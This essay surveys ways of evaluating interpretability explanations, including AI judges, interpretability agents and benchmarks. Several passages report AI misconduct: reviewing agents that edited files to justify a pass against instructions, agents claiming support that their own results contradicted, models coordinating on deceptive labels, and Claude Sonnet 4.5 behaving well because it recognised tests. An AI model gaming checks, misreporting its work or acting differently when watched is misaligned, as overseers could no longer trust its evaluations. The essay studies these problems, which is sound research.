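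Researchers also train models to write descriptions that score well. Heap and colleagues mention a project that generated several descriptions of each neuron and trained a smaller model on the best-scoring ones. If some of those descriptions scored well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, the model can learn to exploit it for every neuron it describes. The private code that worried Bills and colleagues becomes more likely if the models that write and grade descriptions learn from each other's scores. Kim and colleagues cite work in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels for features.

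Repairs do help, and we can estimate how much with the same calculation. If a repair makes loopholes a hundred times rarer, the search can be about a hundred times larger before it finds them as often as it did without the repair. The remaining loopholes are ones nobody has noticed yet, and people find them by reading high-scoring explanations and seeing that something is wrong.

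## Letting an AI agent or judge decide

Some researchers want a language model to take over reading explanations and spotting the bad ones, and to rank the candidates directly by its own judgement.

The best argument for using an AI judge is that science already relies on reviewers who have no formal definition of a good paper. They can often recognise one because they have read many papers and seen how earlier claims failed. They can also object to faults that nobody listed in advance. A reviewer would reject the list of 50 words, and probably the city rule with 25 exceptions, even if nobody had set a length penalty. Language models have been trained on far more papers and criticism than any reviewer has read, and they can assess a million explanations. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) treats them as a practical substitute for costly studies with people, and cites research in which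 strong models agreed closely with people's preferences.

Interpretability also suits automation better than most sciences do. Chenhao Tan, in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls it a "dream problem" for AI research agents, because they can run most of the experiments on a computer and test many claims by intervention. In Tan's view, by 2025 the bottleneck had shifted from running the experiments to reviewing the agents' work and knowing when to trust it.

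### From observation to report

An interpretability agent is a language model that can run experiments on another network and use the results to choose the next experiment. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such agent, HyVE, which was built to explain circuits that someone has already located and works on one component at a time.

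The running example is a small network that reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a", it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The circuit consists of an MLP (a block of neurons that processes each position separately) and an attention head in the next layer.

The agent first wrote code to compare the MLP's outputs for different letters. The output for "x" differed from the others by about 2.65, while the outputs for the other letters differed from one another by 0.07 at most. The agent hypothesised that the MLP signals whether the current letter is "x". To test this, the agent replaced the MLP's output at an "x" with its output at another letter, and then did the reverse. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, so the swapped activation carried nearly all of the difference.

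If the test had refuted the hypothesis, the agent would have proposed another, up to a limit of three rounds per component. After going through every component, the agent describes each one's role and what the whole circuit does.

With no score to guide this search, the language model decides which hypothesis to try, what counts as a test of it, and whether the result is good enough to stop. Researchers then need a way to check whether its decisions are good.

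### Agreement with published explanations

One way to evaluate an agent is to give it a circuit that people have already explained and see whether the agent reaches the same conclusions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this with six published analyses and an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. They told the agent which components belonged to each circuit, and it had to work out what each component did.

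| Circuit | What the network has to do | Components | Published roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, in GPT-2 | Name the person who receives something | 18 | 6 |
| John and Mary, in Pythia | The same | 14 | 7 |
| Years | Continue "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms | Supply the last letter of an acronym | 8 | 3 |
| Coloured objects | Recall the colour of an object on a table | 27 | 3 |
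| Boxes | Recall which object is in a given box | 64 | 4 |

The agent could look at where a head attends, see which words a component's output favours, and swap activations between prompts. In each round it interpreted the latest results, wrote three to five hypotheses and designed new experiments. Across the study it made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component analysis.

For one head in the John and Mary circuit, the agent noticed that nearly all of the head's attention went to the name of the person who wasn't giving anything. It tried other verbs, reversed the order of the names, and planned a test with three people. It concluded that the head picks out a human recipient and promotes that person's name as the next word. The published analysis calls it a "name mover" head.

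A second language model, GPT-5, judged each of the agent's descriptions by choosing the published role that matched it best. Haklay and colleagues found that the agent was competitive with the human researchers but usually didn't match them completely. They also tried a one-shot system, in which the same model received a fixed batch of experimental results and wrote its description in a single pass. Designing its own experiments gave the agent no consistent advantage over the one-shot system.

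These matches are easier to get than they sound, because the judge is answering a multiple-choice question. In the boxes circuit, 40 of the 64 heads have the same published role, fetching the object from the right box, so an agent that gave this description for every head would match 62.5% of the time. The judge also did not need to check the rest of a description. For example, the agent added that the name mover head does not respond to companies, and the match would count even if that was false.

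The published answers also have problems. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia a "previous-token" head, meaning it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. It attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

They also ran 500 examples through the 40 heads that supposedly fetch the object from the correct box. The best head attended most strongly to the correct object in 90% of examples and the worst in 2%, and 28 of the 40 did so in less than half. An agent that accurately reported this low rate for one of those 28 heads could lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

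Nobody has said how often a head must do something before the label applies. A figure of 42% might be impressive for a head with dozens of words to choose from, or it might mean that the head mostly does something else. The original researchers had to settle this when they named the heads, perhaps without noticing. Both a judge and an agent graded on agreement with them have to reproduce that choice.

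### Remembering the answer

Another weakness of the replication test is that the answers are public. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the John and Mary circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, could recall the circuit too. Claude gave no sign during the study that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the published terminology, so a reader of the transcripts would probably not have noticed that it could recall the answer.

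For the boxes circuit, Claude said it did not know the published findings but guessed an algorithm much like the one in the paper. A task like this has a limited number of plausible explanations, so a well-informed guess can match the experts' explanation without any evidence.

To see whether the agent used its experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

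$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}.$$

On the John and Mary circuit, accuracy hardly fell until the noise level $\alpha$ passed 0.7, and then it fell substantially. This drop shows that the agent wasn't working from memory alone. The steady accuracy at lower noise levels could mean that it relied partly on memory, but can also be explained without memory.

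Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the right name in each of ten similar prompts, each 15 words long. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the right name averages at least 0.24. The shuffled copies add a false peak to a random word in each prompt, but each peak raises that word's average by only 0.056, so five would have to land on the same word to hide the right name. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the right name's average could be as low as 0.08. Two false peaks on the same word would then hide it, and at least two are almost certain to coincide. An agent that compared prompts carefully could therefore show much the same pattern without remembering anything.

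Memory might also explain why the agent did no better than the one-shot system, since extra experiments are of little use to a model that already has a good idea of the answer. Haklay and colleagues offer another explanation, and both could be true. Their test scores only the final description, so better research along the way earns no credit.

### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, then exchanging their weights should leave the network's behaviour about the same. They exchanged the weights that determine where a head looks (KQ), and separately the weights that determine what it passes on (OV). They then measured how much the predictions for the next word changed over 40 examples. The distance between two heads is

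$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\Big),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

The agent had sorted the heads into groups by role, and a good grouping should put each head close to the others in its group. Let $a$ be a head's average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is positive if the head is closer to its own group. The table gives the average score over all the heads in a circuit.

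| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| John and Mary, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

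The published groups do much better than random ones, which is some evidence that the experts found something real. The agent's groups are usually worse than the published ones, though its best run beats them on three of the five circuits. On average, the agent beats the one-shot system on two circuits and loses on three, so grading against published answers doesn't fully explain the agent's lack of advantage.

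On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree more with the published groups. Haklay and colleagues suggest running an agent several times and using the score to pick the most coherent result. The score would then become a search objective and need the same scrutiny as any other approximate score.

The test also doesn't score the agent's written descriptions, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly, describe every group wrongly, and still get full marks. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that leaves several of the problems they found unsolved.

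### Circuits with an answer key

Researchers can avoid both memorised answers and doubtful labels by building the circuits themselves. Khan and colleagues assembled AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark of 84 small transformers that implement known programs, such as counting, sorting and matching. An earlier project had compiled the programs into networks, then retrained the networks so that their weights look more natural while each component keeps its function. Khan and colleagues traced 163 components back to the programs and recorded what each one does.

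Khan and colleagues gave each component a short description of its role and one of five tags, such as "indicator" for one that detects a property of the current word and "aggregator" for one that summarises several positions. HyVE had to supply the tag and description for each component and work out the overall task. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared HyVE's descriptions with the reference answers, giving 1 for a correct description, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. Khan and colleagues kept the lower mark.

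| Model running HyVE | Correct tags | Description score | Tasks identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag accuracy overstates how much the agents understood. Three of the tags apply only to MLPs and two only to attention heads. Tagging every MLP a "mapper" and every head an "aggregator", the most common tag for each, would get 104 of the 163 right, or 64%. The description scores measure understanding better, and they are much lower.

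An answer key can reveal errors that a reader would probably miss because the description sounds reasonable. For the network that computes the fraction of "x"s, one description from HyVE was that the attention head attends mainly to the "x"s and produces the running fraction. The head actually attends equally to all earlier positions and averages the signal from the MLP, so the description received only half marks.

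On these circuits, testing hypotheses did seem to help. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks that HyVE identified fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini and from 75% to 65% with Claude. It fell by only a few points with the other two models. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) likewise reports that an agent that tested competing hypotheses wrote better descriptions of features than a one-shot method did. The published circuits may have been a poor test of this benefit, because a model can do well on them without experiments.

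In a sample that Khan and colleagues checked by hand, the three strongest models almost always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but their plans for testing them were often incomplete. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Newer models will probably write fewer broken experiments, but those experiments may still test the wrong thing.

Khan and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. It had the same Claude model and information as HyVE but no fixed procedure, and it identified as many tasks. However, it performed no interventions in 16 of the 31 cases, and in four of those it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network. A judge who saw only the final answers could not have told which explanations had been tested.

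### When there is no key

The agreement between judges in this study bears directly on whether quality can be recognised without being defined. Two graduate students with experience of machine learning graded a sample of HyVE's work, and Khan and colleagues compared their grades with each other and with those of the language models. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

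$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Question for the judges | Is there a reference answer? | Agreement between the two people | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the description give the component's role? | Yes | 0.83 | 0.76 |
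| Does the description give the overall task? | Yes | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Would this experiment test the hypothesis? | No | 0.37 | 0.44 |

When judges have a reference answer, they only have to decide whether two descriptions mean the same thing, and language models do this nearly as consistently as people. But research on a new network has no reference answer, so the third question is the one that matters. The models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, so replacing the models with human judges would not obviously help. In a larger sample, agreement between the two people was 0.46, which is still only moderate.

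This casts some doubt on the claim that experts know a good explanation when they see one. The graders were students, and more experienced researchers might agree more often. But the students disagreed about what makes a fair test even though Khan and colleagues had given them written definitions and an example for each grade. Khan and colleagues left this measure out of the benchmark's official results.

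### Checking the work by running it

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a group of agents based on Claude Code that review interpretability research by running its code as well as reading it. One agent compares the conclusions with the recorded results and the plan with the code. Another tries to reproduce the results without seeing the report, so that it can't copy them. A third looks for evidence that the findings hold for a new model or new data. Each fills in a pass/fail checklist.

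The evaluation covered 30 pieces of research. Agents produced 20 of these, ten replicating known results and ten attempting open questions, and human researchers published the other ten. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure in coherence, which covers whether the plan, code, results and conclusions fit together.

In one serious failure, an agent replicating the John and Mary circuit reported that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, even though its own check showed the circuit retaining −4.2% of the network's performance, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that such agents sometimes repeat a conclusion from the literature regardless of their experimental results. In another replication, the report gave a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The difference arose because the original code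 had used only the first 20 examples, an undisclosed limit that the human reviewer missed.

Human reviewers used the same checklists and found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 others that the reviewers had not. Overall, it agreed with the reviewers on more than 80% of the checklist items. Agreement averaged only about 45% for two restricted versions, one that saw only the final report and one that could read the code but not run it.

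The 51 extra failures are harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, whereas one person reviewed each project once. Some of the 51 are real oversights, like the correlation, and others could be false alarms. The reviewers rated the agents' assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but the reviewers were three of the paper's authors and could see the agents' reasons while rating them. With one reviewer per project, we also can't tell how often two people would have agreed.

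Early versions of the reviewing agents sometimes edited the files they were reviewing to justify a pass, although their instructions forbade it. Stricter instructions and restrictions on file access nearly eliminated this. If a search had rewarded explanations for passing, it could have come to favour those that led the agents to make such edits.

Running the code shows whether the reported experiments happened and gave the reported results, but not whether the explanation is good. The "city names" explanation with its 25 exceptions would reproduce perfectly and do as well as the plain rule on new words. The checklist covers whether effects are "clearly non-trivial" and whether the researchers justified their main choices, but somebody still has to judge what is trivial and what counts as a justification.

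Much of the disagreement between the human reviewers and the agents was over whether repeated blocks of code were redundant, but some was over whether findings generalised. In some cases the agents gave a pass because the early layers of a second model did a broadly similar job, which the reviewers thought proved very little. Tan, who worked on MechEvalAgent, notes that human reviewers also disagree among themselves about what it means for a study to generalise, and says nobody knows how to evaluate an evaluator like this one.

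### Calibrating the judge

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, would object to using expert judgement at all. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. In their view, people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human judgement therefore measures plausibility, and so would a language model that has learned to agree with people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats assessing faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers use different proxies that can lead to different conclusions.

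The objection is right about judges who only read, but not about judges in general, because checking is often easier than discovering. Someone who would never have guessed that an MLP detects the letter "x" can still follow the swap experiment and see that it supports the claim. The experiment then provides the evidence, and the judge recognises that it was the right experiment. Khan and colleagues' graders agreed least on whether an experiment was the right one.

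Supporters of AI judges can reply that a judge doesn't need to share the experts' opinions if researchers calibrate it on networks with known answers. Researchers could give the judge correct and incorrect explanations of circuits like those in AgenticInterpBench, along with the experiments but not the reference answers, and count its mistakes. Khan and colleagues report high agreement, but their judges had the reference answers, so the result doesn't show how well a judge would do without them.

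Overall accuracy would be the wrong measure of a judge. If 90 out of 100 explanations are good, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches none of the bad ones. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) makes a similar point about comparing a judge with people, and recommends measuring the share of human-flagged failures that the judge also flags.

Another option is to have the judge answer questions about an explanation instead of rating it. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a language model reads a printed description of a simple statistical model and answers questions about it, such as what the statistical model would predict for a given input. A program checks the answers, and the description's score is the share of 200 such tests that the language model passes. This is much less subjective than a rating, but the people who wrote the questions still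 decided what a good description should convey, and the score is again only an approximate measure of how good the description is.

Calibration assumes that a judge's mistakes on constructed networks predict its mistakes on natural ones. The circuits in AgenticInterpBench have two components on average and never more than ten, and each component has a definite job because a program specifies it. A constructed network need not contain components with less clear roles, such as a head that attends to the previous token 42% of the time.

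Khan and colleagues ran one test of whether the benchmark results carry over to an ordinarily trained language model, using HyVE on a circuit that adds three numbers in Meta's Llama-3-8B. The circuit has ten components, including some that look important but make little difference when removed. Three people graded the descriptions of these components against roles that Khan and colleagues had established with their own interventions. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had the best description score on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, mainly because it described signals that merely accompany the answer as causes of it.

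This test covered only one circuit, and it evaluated the models as explainers, not as judges. Still, anyone who picked the model with the best description score on the constructed networks would have picked the worst of the three for the real one.

Using a judge to guide a search also assumes that the explanations the search finds are like the ones used to calibrate the judge. Suppose a judge saw one bad explanation of each of the 163 components and rejected them all. At the usual 95% confidence level, it could still accept up to 1.8% of bad explanations. A search that produced 1,000 bad candidates could then find about 18 that the judge would accept, and more if it learned which explanations the judge tends to accept. Researchers can reduce this figure by building new networks to test the judge on, which would also prevent it from relying on memorised answers. But these tests wouldn't show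 how the judge behaves on natural networks, where someone would first have to establish the right answer by other means.

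## Judging an explanation by its purpose or by several virtues

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can test an explanation by using it. If it helps them find the cause of a fault, it is good for that purpose. It may be useless for another purpose, so on this view an explanation has no single score that holds in every context.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has argued for an engineer's standard, under which an interpretation is good to the extent that it is useful. By this standard, noticing that a neuron responds to dogs wouldn't count for much until someone put the observation to use. Casper and his colleagues compared nine interpretability tools by how well they helped people identify 12 hidden triggers in networks. People answered a multiple-choice question about each trigger, and even with the better tools they answered correctly less than half the time on average.

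Some practitioners also think that an explanation's quality depends on its purpose. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) reports interviews with nine AI researchers and practitioners about how they evaluate explanations that AI models write. The interviewees emphasised that there is no single definition of a good explanation, and one said that it depends on the task. Five of the nine still named factual accuracy as useful to measure, so different purposes may share some requirements.

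### A programme built on tasks

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why they had stopped aiming to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now start from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. Because the goal usually concerns future models, they pick a proxy task that they can measure on a current model and that should track progress towards the goal. A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would convince them that they had got closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first and design new ones only when those fail.

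Their main evidence comes from their own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. They found designs that improved the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of dictionary entries in use. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent, but nobody knew what a smaller, nonzero error would allow anyone to do. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few dictionary entries would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, which the team considered useful but not enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

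This is a fair criticism of approximate scores, because reconstruction error can fall for months while researchers learn little about whether their explanations have become more useful. Nanda and his colleagues also want to judge complete reverse engineering by what it enables people to do.

### From a task to a score

An automated search for good explanations needs a numerical score, and *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, University of Oxford, January 2026), a research agenda, proposes a task that could supply one. In the task, a family doctor asks why a medical model recommended against surgery. A second system inspects the model's activations and answers in medical terms, for example that the model gave the patient's age more weight than their strong vital signs. The answer succeeds if it enables the doctor to spot a mistake and fails if it persuades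 the doctor to trust a wrong recommendation. The doctor's opinion of the explanation doesn't enter the score, so explanations aren't rewarded for being persuasive.

To test whether an explanation helps experts catch a model's errors, researchers need to know which of the model's recommendations are wrong, so Barez suggests planting defects in the model. Researchers could train in a bias, implant a false fact, add a backdoor, or train the model to write out reasoning that it doesn't use. They would then count how many of the resulting errors experts catch with the explanation, and how many correct answers those experts wrongly flag. For comparison, other experts would work with no explanation, or with only the model's written reasoning.

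Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and similar groups of doctors review them with different help.

| Help the doctors have | Errors caught, out of 20 | Correct answers flagged, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 | 4 |
| Explanation A | 14 | 24 |
| Explanation B | 12 | 6 |

A search that maximised the number of errors caught would choose explanation A. It would also favour any explanation alarming enough to make doctors flag everything. The score therefore needs a price $c$ for each false alarm, and explanation A wins when

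$$14 - 24c > 12 - 6c, \quad \text{that is, when } c < 1/9.$$

So A is better only if missing an error is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. This relative weight plays a role like that of the penalty $\lambda$, but a hospital can estimate it by comparing the harm of a missed error with the burden of a needless second check, whereas nothing about a neuron determined how many misclassified words an extra entry was worth. The best argument for considering an explanation's purpose is that the purpose provides a basis for setting this weight.

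But scoring candidate explanations with this task is slow. With only 20 errors, the difference between catching 14 and catching 12 could easily be luck. To have a good chance of telling a 70% catch rate from a 60% one, researchers would need about 350 errors for each explanation. If a fifth of the recommendations are wrong and doctors take a minute to review each one, testing 1,000 candidates this way would take them about 29,000 hours.

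An automated search would therefore have to replace the doctors with a model, and Barez's proposed tests include simulated experts. Using simulated doctors brings back the problems with AI judges in a milder form. Researchers can mark a simulated doctor's answers because they know which errors they planted, but they still have to check that explanations that help the simulated doctor also help real ones. Barez's agenda is a proposal without experimental results, so nobody knows yet how closely simulated and real doctors would agree.

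Barez also argues that repairs provide the ground truth that interpretability has lacked. If an explanation attributes a problem to certain components, and changing them fixes it without breaking anything else, then the explanation was right about those components. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because hiding the patient's age from the model would also stop it from giving age too much weight, whichever components the explanation had identified. A failed repair is ambiguous too because, as Barez accepts, networks are redundant and another pathway may produce the same behaviour.

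### A fix without much of an explanation

Nanda and his colleagues illustrate their programme with work by Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Lindsey's team used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in activation space associated with recognising a test. They subtracted this direction from the activations while the model ran, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

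The change from 0% to 8% measures the effect of a fix rather than the quality of an explanation. Nobody had to describe how Sonnet recognises a test, and Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that the understanding behind the fix was highly incomplete. They find this encouraging because it means useful work needn't wait for full understanding. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed partly to find cleaner directions, did no better than the single pair of prompts.

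The same measurement would be a dangerous objective for an automated search. If a program tried thousands of directions and kept the one that raised the rate of misaligned behaviour most, it might well return a direction that makes the model behave badly whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. Nanda and his colleagues name this as a core difficulty, since researchers have to verify that the behaviour they reveal isn't a side effect of their intervention. To do that, they need evidence about what the direction represents. This means they need at least part of an explanation to know whether the fix worked, and they can't use the task result to judge that part.

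*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a more general version of this objection. Interpretability methods have to compete on tasks with methods that ignore a network's internals, so the work that survives is whatever beats those methods, whether or not it produced understanding. A search would make this worse, because nothing in it would favor a candidate that explains the network over one that merely gets the result, unless the task is impossible without an explanation.

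Nanda and his colleagues reply that researchers can choose such tasks. In one experiment, researchers used fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) to give a model a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. A task can also be a prediction. For example, someone who claims to know why a model behaves deceptively should be able to find a minimal change to the prompt that stops the deception.

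These are much better objectives for a search for explanations. A program could score a description of the hidden goal by comparing it with the goal that the researchers planted. It would still reward any method that finds the goal, including questioning the model until it reveals the answer. That is fine for someone auditing a model, but someone who wants to know how the network represents the goal would need to give the program a different task.

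### Success on models that don't exist yet

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao is mainly concerned that the AI systems that matter most will probably look very different from current ones. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, as can happen when someone fixes a bug by changing settings at random. Researchers who know why a method works can better predict which changes to a model would break the method.

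He also compares two ways of finding a bug. A programmer can make the program print a few values, learn a little from each run, and gradually build a picture that may be misleading. Or the programmer can use a debugger to see the program's internal state as it runs, and quickly discover several wrong assumptions. Gao expects mechanistic understanding to help in the same way when researchers can't use a model's outward behaviour to distinguish between hypotheses, such as whether or not it is scheming.

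Nanda and his colleagues take the problem of unfamiliar models seriously. They warn that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy task will fit its quirks. For example, a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss any model that deceives people strategically. They recommend that researchers keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, test on different data, and replace the task when it no longer tracks the goal. This is the same repair strategy used for approximate scores, and it has the same weakness, because somebody has to notice the problem. They can reasonably answer that a complete explanation of a current model might not carry over to a very different one either.

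Gao thinks the field can make progress without an exact definition of full understanding. He would measure understanding with demanding tests, such as causal scrubbing or replacing a feature's real activations with predicted ones. He reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests he and others can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests and move to stronger ones as their methods improve.

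If every candidate explanation scores zero, an automated search has no guidance, because no small change improves the score. The search would need to use Gao's weaker tests, despite their flaws. Task scores usually avoid this problem because they measure partial success, such as catching 12 errors instead of 8.

In a reply to Gao, one reader doubted that the ambitious aim makes sense, because a network contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network. If the aim is only to answer questions much more reliably than other methods do, the reader saw little reason to distinguish it from pragmatic work. This objection is strong against full human understanding as a standard, but weaker against Christiano's plan, in which only a program has to read the explanation.

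Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had the opposite worry. One commenter argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work. The first commenter's examples suggest that researchers who score early versions of a theory by the practical problems each one solves might discard a theory that needs years to become useful. An automated search that discards every candidate without an immediate practical use would make the same mistake much faster.

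### One neuron, two tasks

Choosing a task also means choosing a criterion, as an example from Barez's agenda shows. A neuron in a medical model fires for a patient aged 72. It might detect old age, risk factors in general, or any number above 50. An experimenter can tell the first two apart by testing the model on a young patient with many risk factors and an elderly patient with few.

Suppose the neuron detects risk factors, and the model wrongly recommends against surgery for a healthy 72-year-old. The explanation "this neuron detects old age" is false, but it would help the doctor catch the error by drawing attention to the patient's age, so it scores well if the task is error detection. The same explanation does harm if the task is to correct the model, because an engineer who deletes the neuron to remove an age bias would also remove the model's legitimate assessment of risk.

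An explanation's usefulness depends on the reader as well as the task. In another of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The explanation shows that the flight hardly influenced the model. The agenda says the model overlooked a more probable diagnosis, jet lag. Many doctors would worry instead about a blood clot in the lung, which long flights make more likely and which can be fatal. The same explanation could therefore lead one reader to make a life-saving correction and another to make the model worse. Barez acknowledges that experts disagree and have blind spots, but the score still has to come from a particular group of experts.

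Researchers could test explanations on several tasks with several kinds of reader and keep those that do well on average, but they would then have to decide how much each task counts. This is still easier to argue about than the proper value of $\lambda$, because people who disagree about whether error detection matters more than repair can discuss patients and consequences.

### Four conditions for a valid explanation

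Philosophers of science have long asked which of two competing theories to prefer, and most of their answers don't depend on who is asking. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this tradition to neural networks. They argue that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its behaviour, namely the steps it computes. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate values at each layer closely match the network's activations. Matching only the final outputs isn't enough, because two different procedures can produce the same outputs.

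They require a valid explanation to meet four conditions:

- It is model-level, meaning it is about the network itself and not about the way people sample its outputs or the larger system around it.
- It is ontic, meaning it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning it gives an unbroken, step-by-step chain of causes.
- It is falsifiable, meaning it makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

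"The cube is heavy because it contains tungsten atoms" refers to real things but leaves out how the atoms make it heavy. "Shark attacks predict high ice cream sales" may be true, but it gives no causes. Similarly, labeling a neuron "city names" gives at best part of a valid explanation, because the label leaves out how the network makes the neuron fire.

A program can't easily check all four conditions. To check whether an explanation is ontic, for example, it would have to determine whether a feature exists in the network or is only a convenient description, a question researchers haven't settled.

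### A list of virtues

Many valid explanations are still poor. In *Evaluating Explanations*, the same two researchers therefore add a list of virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, drawn from four accounts of science. The Bayesian account concerns what should raise our confidence in a theory. The Kuhnian account comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, and the Deutschian account from the physicist David Deutsch. The nomological account holds that to explain something is to deduce it from a general law.

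| Account | Virtue | What it means for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Accuracy | It makes the observed data probable |
| Bayesian | Descriptiveness | It makes each observation probable by itself |
| Bayesian | Co-explanation | It accounts for how the observations go together |
| Bayesian | Precision | Its predictions are narrow and rule out a lot |
| Bayesian | Power | It makes narrow predictions about single observations |
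| Bayesian | Unification | It makes narrow predictions about how observations go together |
| Bayesian | Prior | It was probable given what we already knew |
| Kuhnian | Consistency | It doesn't contradict itself |
| Kuhnian | Simplicity | It needs few entities, a short description or a short program |
| Kuhnian | Fruitfulness | It predicts data that nobody had when they wrote it |
| Deutschian | Falsifiability | An observation could show it to be wrong |
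| Deutschian | Being hard to vary | Small changes make it worse |
| Nomological | Lawfulness | It appeals to general laws |

Kuhn's list also included accuracy and scope, and the framework treats scope as unification. Falsifiability appears both here and among the four conditions.

Four of the Bayesian virtues come from splitting accuracy and precision into two parts each. For accuracy, if $E$ is the explanation and $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ are the observations that together make up the data $x$, then

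$$\log P(x \mid E) = \underbrace{\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid E)}_{\text{descriptiveness}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}}_{\text{co-explanation}}.$$

Suppose two neurons fire on the same five of ten words. One explanation is that each neuron independently fires at random on half of all words. Another is that the first neuron does this and the second copies it. Both explanations give each of the 20 observations a probability of 1/2, so with logarithms to base 2, both have a descriptiveness of −20 bits. The independent explanation gives the whole set of observations a probability of $2^{-20}$, so its co-explanation is 0 bits. The copying explanation gives the set a probability of $2^{-10}$, because the first neuron's firing determines the second's, so its co-explanation is 10 bits. Scores that grade descriptions one feature at a time don't reflect this difference.

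Precision splits into power and unification in the same way, except that it averages over the data we would expect if the explanation were true.

### Virtues as objectives

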